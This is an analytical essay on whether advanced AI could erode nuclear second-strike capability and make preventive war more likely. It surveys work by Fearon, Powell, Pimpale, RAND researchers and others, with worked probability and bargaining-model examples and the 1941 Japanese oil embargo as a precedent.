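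Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to disarming a rival. In passages of *Situational Awareness* quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the advantage from AI would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of mere months might be enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue rivals whose nuclear deterrents still worked, for example by using advanced drones or a cyberattack that wrecked their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel those deterrents and leave rivals at the leading state's mercy. They suggest that AI might bring this about by locating submarines, pinpointing mobile launchers or stopping retaliatory missiles in flight.

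Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says an attacker would have to keep the victim from *launching on warning*, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. It would also have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that escaped. Its leaders would have to overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with small warheads could weaken that restraint by reducing the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. He thinks all of this is physically possible and that the main obstacle has always been cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth.

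### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it and adds noise. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signs from many kinds of sensor. These include sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and radar satellites that can sometimes pick out a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that probe the water with lasers, which might find a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would keep losing contact, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once the satellites found it.

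A defender can make its missile submarines harder to track in several ways, some of them cheap. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, false sensor data and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests drones that imitate a missile submarine and adjust their signature as they go. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay close to home, where their own forces can hunt whatever is following them. A footnote to Fearon's chapter raises the possibility of moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

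Specialists have been too confident before that nuclear forces could stay hidden. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green show that during and after the Cold War the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles much better than most analysts believed. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, Winter-Levy says, the US Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one could lose most of its large cities.

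### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or beneath cloud. Finding them is the kind of work AI already does well. American satellites and listening posts collect more data than analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Even an approximate position would help, because in most of the unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed for each truck.

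In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), Fetter and Sankaran think a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, launchers and bombers. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that autonomous weapons such as small drones might attack nuclear weapons and command posts directly and very quickly.

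Pimpale would look for the launchers with the same radar satellites that search for submarines. These satellites work in darkness and through cloud, so the launchers would lose some of their cover, but they wouldn't see into tunnels. Many of the countermeasures need no advanced AI. A defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or make the real ones drive faster. In a crisis it could also shoot at the satellites, although that would itself be a dangerous escalation.

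Edward Geist, a researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to merge sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, because a defender can always add more decoys. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He doubts that even a very capable AI could give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the odds of success, because a first strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that must all work at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it.

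### Command networks

An attacker might not need to destroy the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them, but that is difficult to do completely. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American nuclear command network, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations, and the Modern War Institute puts the figure above 250. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing where they are doesn't help an attacker much. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to break such a network, and also the hardest to assess.

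Fearon proposes cutting nuclear systems off from other networks much more strictly than today, and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. States also plan for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. An attack on the command network of a country with such arrangements could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

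Hackers would also struggle to know whether their software worked. A trial on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system. A more modest aim is to gain time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an attack on the leadership and its communications might delay a decision by minutes or hours, and treats this as useful mainly because the attacker would no longer have to hit every launcher at the same moment.

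### Missile defence

An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than half an hour. It can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and cost less than the interceptors fired at them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

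Pimpale expects AI to change the economics. He gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending race. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the side building interceptors would win. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold one that he forecasts would only make the two prices equal. (In a longer technical version, Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, does speak of "orders of magnitude".)

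Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, which leaves 31–51% for building and launching. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by between a half and two-thirds. To bring total costs down to a tenth of their current level, AI would also have to cut building and launching costs by 70–80%. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, since the price of components includes a lot of engineering and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

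Another drawback of interceptors in orbit is that most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, 10,000 could stop about six such missiles fired together from one place, and fewer if the missiles were of a faster type. The tens of thousands that Pimpale proposes might therefore stop the missiles that a first strike had missed, but not a whole arsenal. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. If such factories existed, that would be enough on these figures.

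Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon points out that smugglers get large amounts of drugs past determined governments, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A state that feared a missile shield could hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's country in advance.

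### Two hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 200 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, two launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995% against each, which no armed force could establish without tests.

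Independence is a strong assumption, though. The launchers may share a command network, and the attacker may depend on one type of sensor for all of them. The other cases below start from the same example, with extra probabilities invented for illustration.

| Case | Missiles expected to get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher destroyed with 99% probability, independently | 2 | 13% |
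| Also a 70% chance that a disabled command network stops every launch | 0.6 | 74% |
| Also defences that stop each surviving missile with 90% probability | 0.2 | 82% |
| Also a 10% chance that the defender launches everything on warning | 22 | 12% |
| Failures come together: a 95% chance that all are destroyed, and a 5% chance that a fifth survive | 2 | 95% |

An attacker can benefit greatly from a weakness that the launchers share. If the command network is down in seven cases out of ten, the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 13% to 74%, even though the attacker is no better at hitting launchers. This is the best argument for taking cyberattacks seriously and for combining them with a partial missile defence. It is also a reason for the defender to keep its launchers as different from each other as possible and to let some of them fire without the network.

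The last case has the same average as the first but is a different kind of gamble. The attacker has a 95% chance of escaping completely and a 5% chance that 40 missiles get through, perhaps because a single decoy design fools all its sensors. An AI system that recommended such a strike might be right about the 95% and still be advising its government to risk losing 40 cities. The example also leaves out submarines, and a single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

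### How much time the defender has

The argument that a disarming strike would fail rests largely on countermeasures, which take time to develop. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a state working on such timescales might not keep ahead of an opponent whose AI had sharply accelerated science. The case imagined by Pruet and colleagues, in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster than usual, would be an example.

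A rival can put out dummy trucks and road netting much faster than it can build submarines. The attacker also has to build satellites and interceptors, and its rival could watch them going up. The Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. A lead of four to nine months in AI models is short by comparison, so the leader would have to speed up construction as well as design, and keep its rival from doing the same.

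*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an American lead in AI would probably not cancel China's nuclear deterrent. China has only about 600 warheads, but it also has its own AI industry, which it could probably use before long to strengthen its forces. Russia has far more warheads but hardly any ability to compete in AI, so it could become vulnerable in the long run. Small nuclear powers are the most exposed. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a country time, and protects it permanently only if the country uses that time to catch up in AI.

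The same post describes how a country with a lead in AI might coerce a rival without disarming it. The country could build up overwhelming conventional strength and demand small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war. One of the post's examples is the United States pressing for Taiwan's independence while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war would be unwinnable. But the country making the demands can't know in advance which one would provoke a nuclear war, and the rival's leaders may not know either.

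A surprise invention could make all these estimates wrong. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for others to respond, could change the calculation. Fearon replies that people can hardly have a useful discussion of policy if they may assume that AI could do anything physics allows. On that assumption, he argues, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all such work at once, by force if necessary, and racing to build it first would make little sense. He is right that this makes planning very hard, but it doesn't make the invention less likely. For the methods described so far, the evidence favours the defender, at least where the defender is as large and technically capable as China.

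### Acting on a false belief

Governments may act before the technology works. An older RAND study of AI and nuclear strategy concluded that the effects depend at least as much on what adversaries believe about AI as on what it can do. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, makes a similar argument about AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that fears of a disarming strike may be unjustified, but warn that such fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

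A state that lost confidence in its deterrent could build more warheads, rely more on launching on warning or, at worst, attack before its rival was ready. It might also hand more of the launch decision to machines. Horowitz (2026) thinks nuclear-armed states are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they aren't confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

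The Modern War Institute sees a possible benefit in this uncertainty, since a state that can't trust its picture of the enemy's forces has less reason to strike first. That probably holds for the attacker, who needs to be nearly certain of success, but a much lower chance of success is enough to alarm the defender. If a first strike had a 13% chance of destroying the defender's whole deterrent, almost any attacker would be put off, but the defender would still be unlikely to leave its forces as they were. If it switched to launching on warning of an attack, a false alarm could start a nuclear war even though no rival had the means to disarm it.

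## When would a state attack rather than fall behind?

A state that doubts its deterrent could build more missiles, or it could attack while it is still strong enough to gain by fighting. Political scientists have a well-developed explanation for such preventive wars, which applies even when both governments are rational and well informed and would prefer peace.

### Why the two sides can't simply make a deal

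War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Two countries with an even chance of winning a war over a province could divide it in half and keep their armies and cities. Fearon's much-cited 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such settlements.

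Governments may know things about their own strength that they can't safely reveal. In 1904, Japan's leaders understood their army much better than the Russians did, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. AI could create more secrets of this kind, since a country can hardly prove that it knows of an unrepaired software flaw without helping its rival fix it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

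Fearon's other answer is the *commitment problem*, which would remain even if both sides knew everything. No court or police force can make a state keep its word. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength against a rival, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now.

Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. The rising state is still the weaker one, so it has to offer its rival enough to prevent an attack. It can give up everything in dispute this year, but for later years it can credibly promise only the share it could not then win by force. If these offers together are worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival attacks.

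Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power in one period must exceed the *bargaining surplus*, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force. The surplus exists because war is wasteful, and it is larger when war would be more destructive. A modest shift can therefore be enough to cause a war that would destroy little, but a very destructive war requires an enormous shift. Speed also matters, because the condition compares the surplus with the change in a single period.

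Sovereignty over Taiwan seems impossible to divide between Beijing and Taipei, but Powell argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war by itself. Even if only one side could have the prize, both would do better to draw lots, with the same odds as they would have in a war, because they would avoid the destruction. The loser, however, could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway. The argument implies that avoiding war, even in a dispute of this kind, depends on whether each side can trust the other to keep an agreement.

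### A worked example

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, and one of them expects to become weaker. Let p1 be its chance of winning a war now and p2 its chance after the shift in power. Let c be what war costs it, spread over the years, and let d be the weight it puts on next year compared with this year. If it fights now, it can expect p1 − c every year from now on, which is worth in total:

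(p1 − c) / (1 − d)

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival is stronger and, in this version, dictates the terms. It leaves the declining state only what that state could still get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would bring a loss. Peace is therefore worth at best:

1 + d × max(0, p2 − c) / (1 − d)

With p1 = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, war now is worth 3 to the declining state. If it expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.45, peace is worth up to 3.25, and it has no reason to attack. If it expects its chance to fall to 0.1, it will get nothing after this year, so peace is worth only 1 and attacking looks better.

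The same drop does not lead to war if it is slow enough. If the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by four percentage points a year, peace in the first year would be worth up to 3.34. Peace would be the better choice in every later year too, because the declining state would never lose enough at once to make a war worthwhile.

No government would know in advance whether a rival's AI was about to transform the balance of power. Suppose instead that the declining state's chance of winning might fall to 0.1 but will otherwise stay at 0.5. Peace is worth 1 if the fall happens and 3.7 if it doesn't, while attacking now is worth 3. Attacking is then the better choice if the chance of the fall exceeds 0.7/2.7, or about 26%. A government could therefore prefer to attack even if it thought its rival would probably not overtake it.

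That threshold depends heavily on the cost of war:

| Cost of war to the attacker (c) | Value of war now | Chance of the fall above which attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 1 | never pays |
| 0.5 | 0 | never pays |

With these numbers, the declining state already has no incentive to attack when c is 0.4. Once c is above 0.5, war is worth less than nothing, while peace is worth at least the 1 that the state can get this year, so no shift in power, however certain, makes attack worthwhile. A nuclear war would put c far above either level, so between two nuclear powers the argument for attacking holds only if the attacker thinks it can keep the war small.

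Even a modest risk of escalation greatly raises the expected losses from a small war. If an attacker would lose 0.1 in a limited strike and 2 in a nuclear war, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute, a 10% chance of escalation would raise its expected loss from 0.1 to 0.29. At about 16%, the expected loss would reach 0.4, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

Fearon's own model, as Powell restates it, gives a similar result. It assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize and that both states care a great deal about the future. The declining state attacks if the shift in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives the war, is larger than the fraction destroyed. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state would attack over a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed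 100 points, which is impossible.

These models leave out much that matters for AI. In the example, a war settles the dispute permanently, but bombing data centres might delay a rival by only a year or two. The declining state can only attack or wait, whereas a real one could also spy, sabotage or spend more on its own AI. The example also has only one balance of power. Near Taiwan, China's missiles might be improving its position while American AI was making it worse.

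Changing either of two other assumptions could reverse the answer. In the example, the lowest possible payoff from peace is zero, but a government might believe that falling behind would mean its destruction. It might then accept even a high risk of nuclear war. The example also assumes that the winner will take all it can. If the rising state had the same war costs and gave up as much as it could credibly promise, the declining state would get p2 + c each year. Even after a fall to 0.1 it would receive 0.3, so peace would be worth 3.7 and it wouldn't attack. A country's decision could therefore depend as much on how it expects its rival to behave after winning as on how far behind it expects to be.

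### What would make an attack over AI more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this body of theory to AGI. Burdette and Demelash wrote it for RAND, a research organisation that works mainly on security policy, and later revised it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework in his AI research newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025): the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway.

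Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come fast, and that the first country's advantage will last. Powell's theory also involves a large, rapid shift in power, but Burdette and Demelash add that the advantage must be durable.

Experts disagree about whether the change would be so fast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But if Ding is right that AI's military effects will be slow, a rival's position would fall by something like four points a year rather than 40 points at once. Writing about the RAND study, Clark similarly says that states may feel they have time to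 catch up if AI spreads slowly.

A limited shift in power can also be dangerous. Levy, a political scientist, argues that such shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, most clearly when a state acquires nuclear weapons. AI has no equivalent that everyone recognises. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI, and benchmark scores don't show when a country has become able to disarm another. This probably makes a planned attack less likely, since leaders would struggle to agree on when to launch it. But a spectacular event, such as a cyberattack that shut down part of a country's military network, could serve as a threshold and leave leaders very little time to think.

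The second variable is whether an attack would achieve its purpose. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Copies of a company's model weights and most of its researchers might survive a strike on the buildings where it trained its models. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres if AGI turns out to depend on very large ones, so that an attacker couldn't stop the work by destroying a few sites. These obstacles apply less to advanced chip factories, because so many of them are in Taiwan.

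The harms to the attacker include retaliation, lost trade and the risk of escalation, and the worked example shows how quickly they can outweigh the gains. An attack large enough to stop the rival's AI programme would also be hard to distinguish from the start of a general war, while one small enough to look like a limited operation might not slow the rival down much.

The fourth variable is what leaders expect to happen. If they think war is coming anyway, they have little extra to lose by fighting sooner. Burdette and Demelash also include the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war. In the worked example, this is the assumption that the rival dictates the terms from next year on.

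They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, because an attack would require one government to hold several unusual beliefs at once. Its leaders would have to expect a decisive shift that left them "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction", and also think that they could prevent it by force without setting off a general war. China's nuclear deterrent supports this judgement. If the deterrent is likely to survive American advances in AI, attacking the United States would endanger the Chinese state more than falling behind would.

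### Why the leader might attack

Burdette and Demelash also think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The attacker would then be the country that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it, whereas most discussions of the subject concentrate on the country that is behind.

The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose AGI has given the leader a 90% chance of winning a war, and it fears that a rival's own AGI would bring that back to 50%. The fall is 40 points, as before, and the cost of war is again 0.2. War now is worth 7, while peace is worth 7.3 if the rival fails to build AGI and 3.7 if it succeeds. Attacking is therefore the better choice once the rival's chance of success exceeds about 8%, compared with 26% for the country that started level with its rival. The leader gives up less by fighting immediately because it would probably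 win, and it has a large advantage to protect.

AGI might also reduce the leader's expected losses from attacking, for example if the leader could disable a rival's data centres through a cyberattack and block any response. The leader would also know that the technology worked, whereas a country without it would be acting on a forecast. But all of this assumes that AGI reduces the leader's expected losses even against a rival with nuclear weapons. If it doesn't, the leader faces the same risk of nuclear retaliation as any other attacker.

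The findings make it harder for advisers to decide what to tell governments. Clark asks whether it is better to tell leaders how powerful AI might become, or to say little and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Leaders who don't take AGI seriously won't go to war over it, but they also won't prepare for it. Clark leaves the question open, although he acknowledges that most people would immediately favour telling them. Whatever advisers choose, a government that publicly describes AI as a route to dominance also tells its rivals how much they have to fear.

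### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more pessimistic argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for a rapid American programme to build superintelligence rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But if both are true, China and Russia would see the programme as a threat to their existence and would have good reason to attack it.

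Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why rivals of the United States might not attack, and they see a problem with each. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand its importance. The United States might keep its programme secret, but the work would need too many chips and too much electricity to hide. Or the rivals might believe that they could win the race themselves, but then the United States might well lose it.

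A country that is behind would be much less likely to attack if it believed it could still win the race. Suppose the winner of the race would have a 90% chance of winning a war and the loser 10%, with the other numbers the same as before. A country that is behind then does better by staying in the race than by attacking if it thinks it has at least a 32% chance of coming first. A lead of four to nine months may leave China believing it has such a chance. A longer lead, or export controls that made it impossible to catch up, could end that belief. Policies that make the United States more likely to win could therefore also make an attack on it more likely.

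Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. They suggest that the attacker might bet on a limited war, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, it might not retaliate with its full arsenal. They think the option of a non-nuclear attack could make a state more likely to strike first, because such an attack would seem less dangerous. For the same reason, the worked example assumes that the attacker would lose little from a limited strike. This reasoning fails if leaders put the chance of escalation much above 16%.

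Their conclusion and the RAND study's could both be right. Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because they want to show where the case for racing leads. Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely an attack is when leaders may not believe in that advantage. War could be unlikely because few leaders believe in it, and any leader who does could still have a strong reason not to race.

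Others consider an attack more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to AI and finds a significant risk of an attack, mainly because of commitment problems. Rendall and colleagues also list war among three great dangers of an AI race, with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. But they emphasise confusion more than deliberate calculation, arguing that a race would speed up military automation, make the balance of power harder to judge and spread the fear that it was shifting. These effects would be most dangerous in a crisis that had begun for some other reason.

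That is closer to what Fearon calls pre-emptive war, where striking first gives an advantage. He compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful settlement is stable if the gain from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If war cost each side 20% of the value of what was in dispute, striking first would have to raise a country's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, for example from 30% to 75%, to make every settlement unstable. Fearon thinks such cases are rare. He expects a smaller first-strike advantage to make other causes of war worse, because it reduces the range of settlements that both sides would keep to. AI-assisted cyberattacks could have this effect if they worked best as a surprise.

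### The race as a game

Researchers at RAND have also used game theory to study why countries race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, R, which represents risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or instability between great powers.

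Accelerating while the other country holds back raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Acceleration is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > R

If the rival is already accelerating, R no longer affects the choice, because both countries will bear it anyway. Holding back would only reduce a country's chance of coming first.

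Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 1.6, before subtracting R. If R is 1, both countries accelerate and each ends up with 5, although each would have had 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If R is 3, a country that accelerates alone ends up worse off, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would still face the risk and would be more likely to lose. This is a *coordination game*, in which each country wants to be cautious only if the other is. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence in much the same way and call it a trust dilemma.

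Convincing both governments that AGI is dangerous would therefore help but might not be enough. Each also has to know that the other agrees and is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

They extend the model to repeated rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when caution earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. In the first example above, accelerating alone gains 0.6 after subtracting the risk. If caution earned 0.1 more per round from ordinary AI, cooperation would hold only while the chance of AGI in each round stayed below about 14%. So an agreement could work for years and then collapse as AGI came close. It is also unclear whether caution would earn more in the meantime, since companies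 that release better models sooner tend to attract more customers.

Countries can also sustain cooperation by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, but this depends on being able to detect cheating. In another RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant policy is for each to sabotage the other. Root adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

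The model by Abraham and colleagues is more useful for understanding racing than war, because neither country can choose to attack and conflict appears only as part of the shared cost. The authors also list several simplifications that could change the results. The two countries have identical payoffs and the same information, and the model combines the benefits of inventing AGI with those of using it. If AGI could be copied cheaply and quickly enough, the loser could end up nearly as well off as the winner, and there would be much less reason to race.

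### Can the leader promise restraint?

If fear of what the winner of an AI race would do can cause a war, a country that expects to win could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, which means using AI to end their existence as independent states. The purpose is to protect the United States, since a war against a near-equal would do it enormous damage even if it was likely to win.

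One difficulty, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that promises made today have to hold in a world where the United States is far stronger. This is an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem. A treaty penalty or large financial guarantee that looks serious now might look trivial once AI has multiplied the economy. The United States' past good behaviour is also weak evidence that it would keep its promises, because other countries were able to resist it then.

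The *type shift* problem is that a state's intentions can change, whereas most theories of signalling assume that a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, especially when they discover how much they could get away with. Beijing might believe the current American government's assurances and still worry about the next government. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so no one can look to past behaviour for reassurance.

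States normally make promises more believable through costly signals, actions that a bluffing government would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops in a crisis. One type is *tying hands*, in which a government ensures that it will suffer if it later breaks its promise. For example, a president could publicly swear to respect other countries' sovereignty and suffer politically for going back on it. To convince a suspicious rival, though, the penalty would have to outweigh everything an aggressive American government could gain from dominance. Otherwise such a government could make the same promise and break it later. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith the next time they deal with the offender, but a country whose sovereignty had been violated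 might not get that chance.

A more promising approach is to use what Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*, which make trampling difficult or impossible. They also consider writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, changing who controls the most powerful systems inside government, and adding hardware that prevents AI from acquiring certain abilities. They regard some of their other ideas as highly speculative. To know that any of these measures were in place, a rival would have to inspect very secret systems, and the United States would have to let it.

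Private ownership of American AI companies may not reassure Beijing. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Chinese military researchers treated its success as evidence of American state power. A company's promise about its models would therefore probably need government backing.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic once they allow for a rival's doubts. Beijing might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to trample China. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 60%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the previous condition holds. The chance of all three is then about 34%, which is above the 26% threshold for attacking in the worked example. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 24%, and attacking would no longer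 be worthwhile. This could work without China trusting the United States, as long as China became somewhat less certain that it would be trampled. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise of American restraint wouldn't need to last forever.

A country can also make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. If China did the same, each country would have less to gain by attacking and less to fear from being second, without having to believe the other's promises. But some defences also make attack easier. A missile shield that helped a country survive its rival's first strike would also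 help it survive retaliation if it struck first.

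## What did earlier rivalries over technology lead to?

Great powers have often feared a rival's technology or lost access to something their armed forces depended on. In the best-known cases of the past century, this led to war between great powers only once, when Japan attacked the United States in 1941. The other cases ended in crises, or in restraint that historians discovered only decades later.

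### Japan's oil, 1941

The oil embargo on Japan is the closest precedent for American export controls on AI chips. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports in stages, starting with aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil sales stopped, and historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete ban. Britain followed the American lead, as did the Dutch, who controlled the oilfields of what is now Indonesia.

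Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less in a major war. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China, as Washington demanded, or try to make synthetic fuel, which would take too long. They could also seize the Dutch oilfields, but American forces in the Philippines lay beside the tanker route to Japan. The naval balance was also turning against Japan. Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, and Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to 30% by 1944.

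The United States tried to deter Japan by keeping its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and sending heavy bombers to the Philippines. These forces were too weak to prevent an attack, and they became its first targets in December 1941. Several of Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they expected their position to get worse every month, an extreme case of the commitment problem.

Being cut off from chips should be less urgent than being cut off from oil. A warship stops when it runs out of fuel, but a data centre can keep running on the chips it already has, although its owner falls behind competitors who can buy better ones. China also makes some of its own chips, whereas Japan had almost no oil. And Japan's leaders did not have to consider nuclear retaliation, because no country had nuclear weapons yet.

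### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

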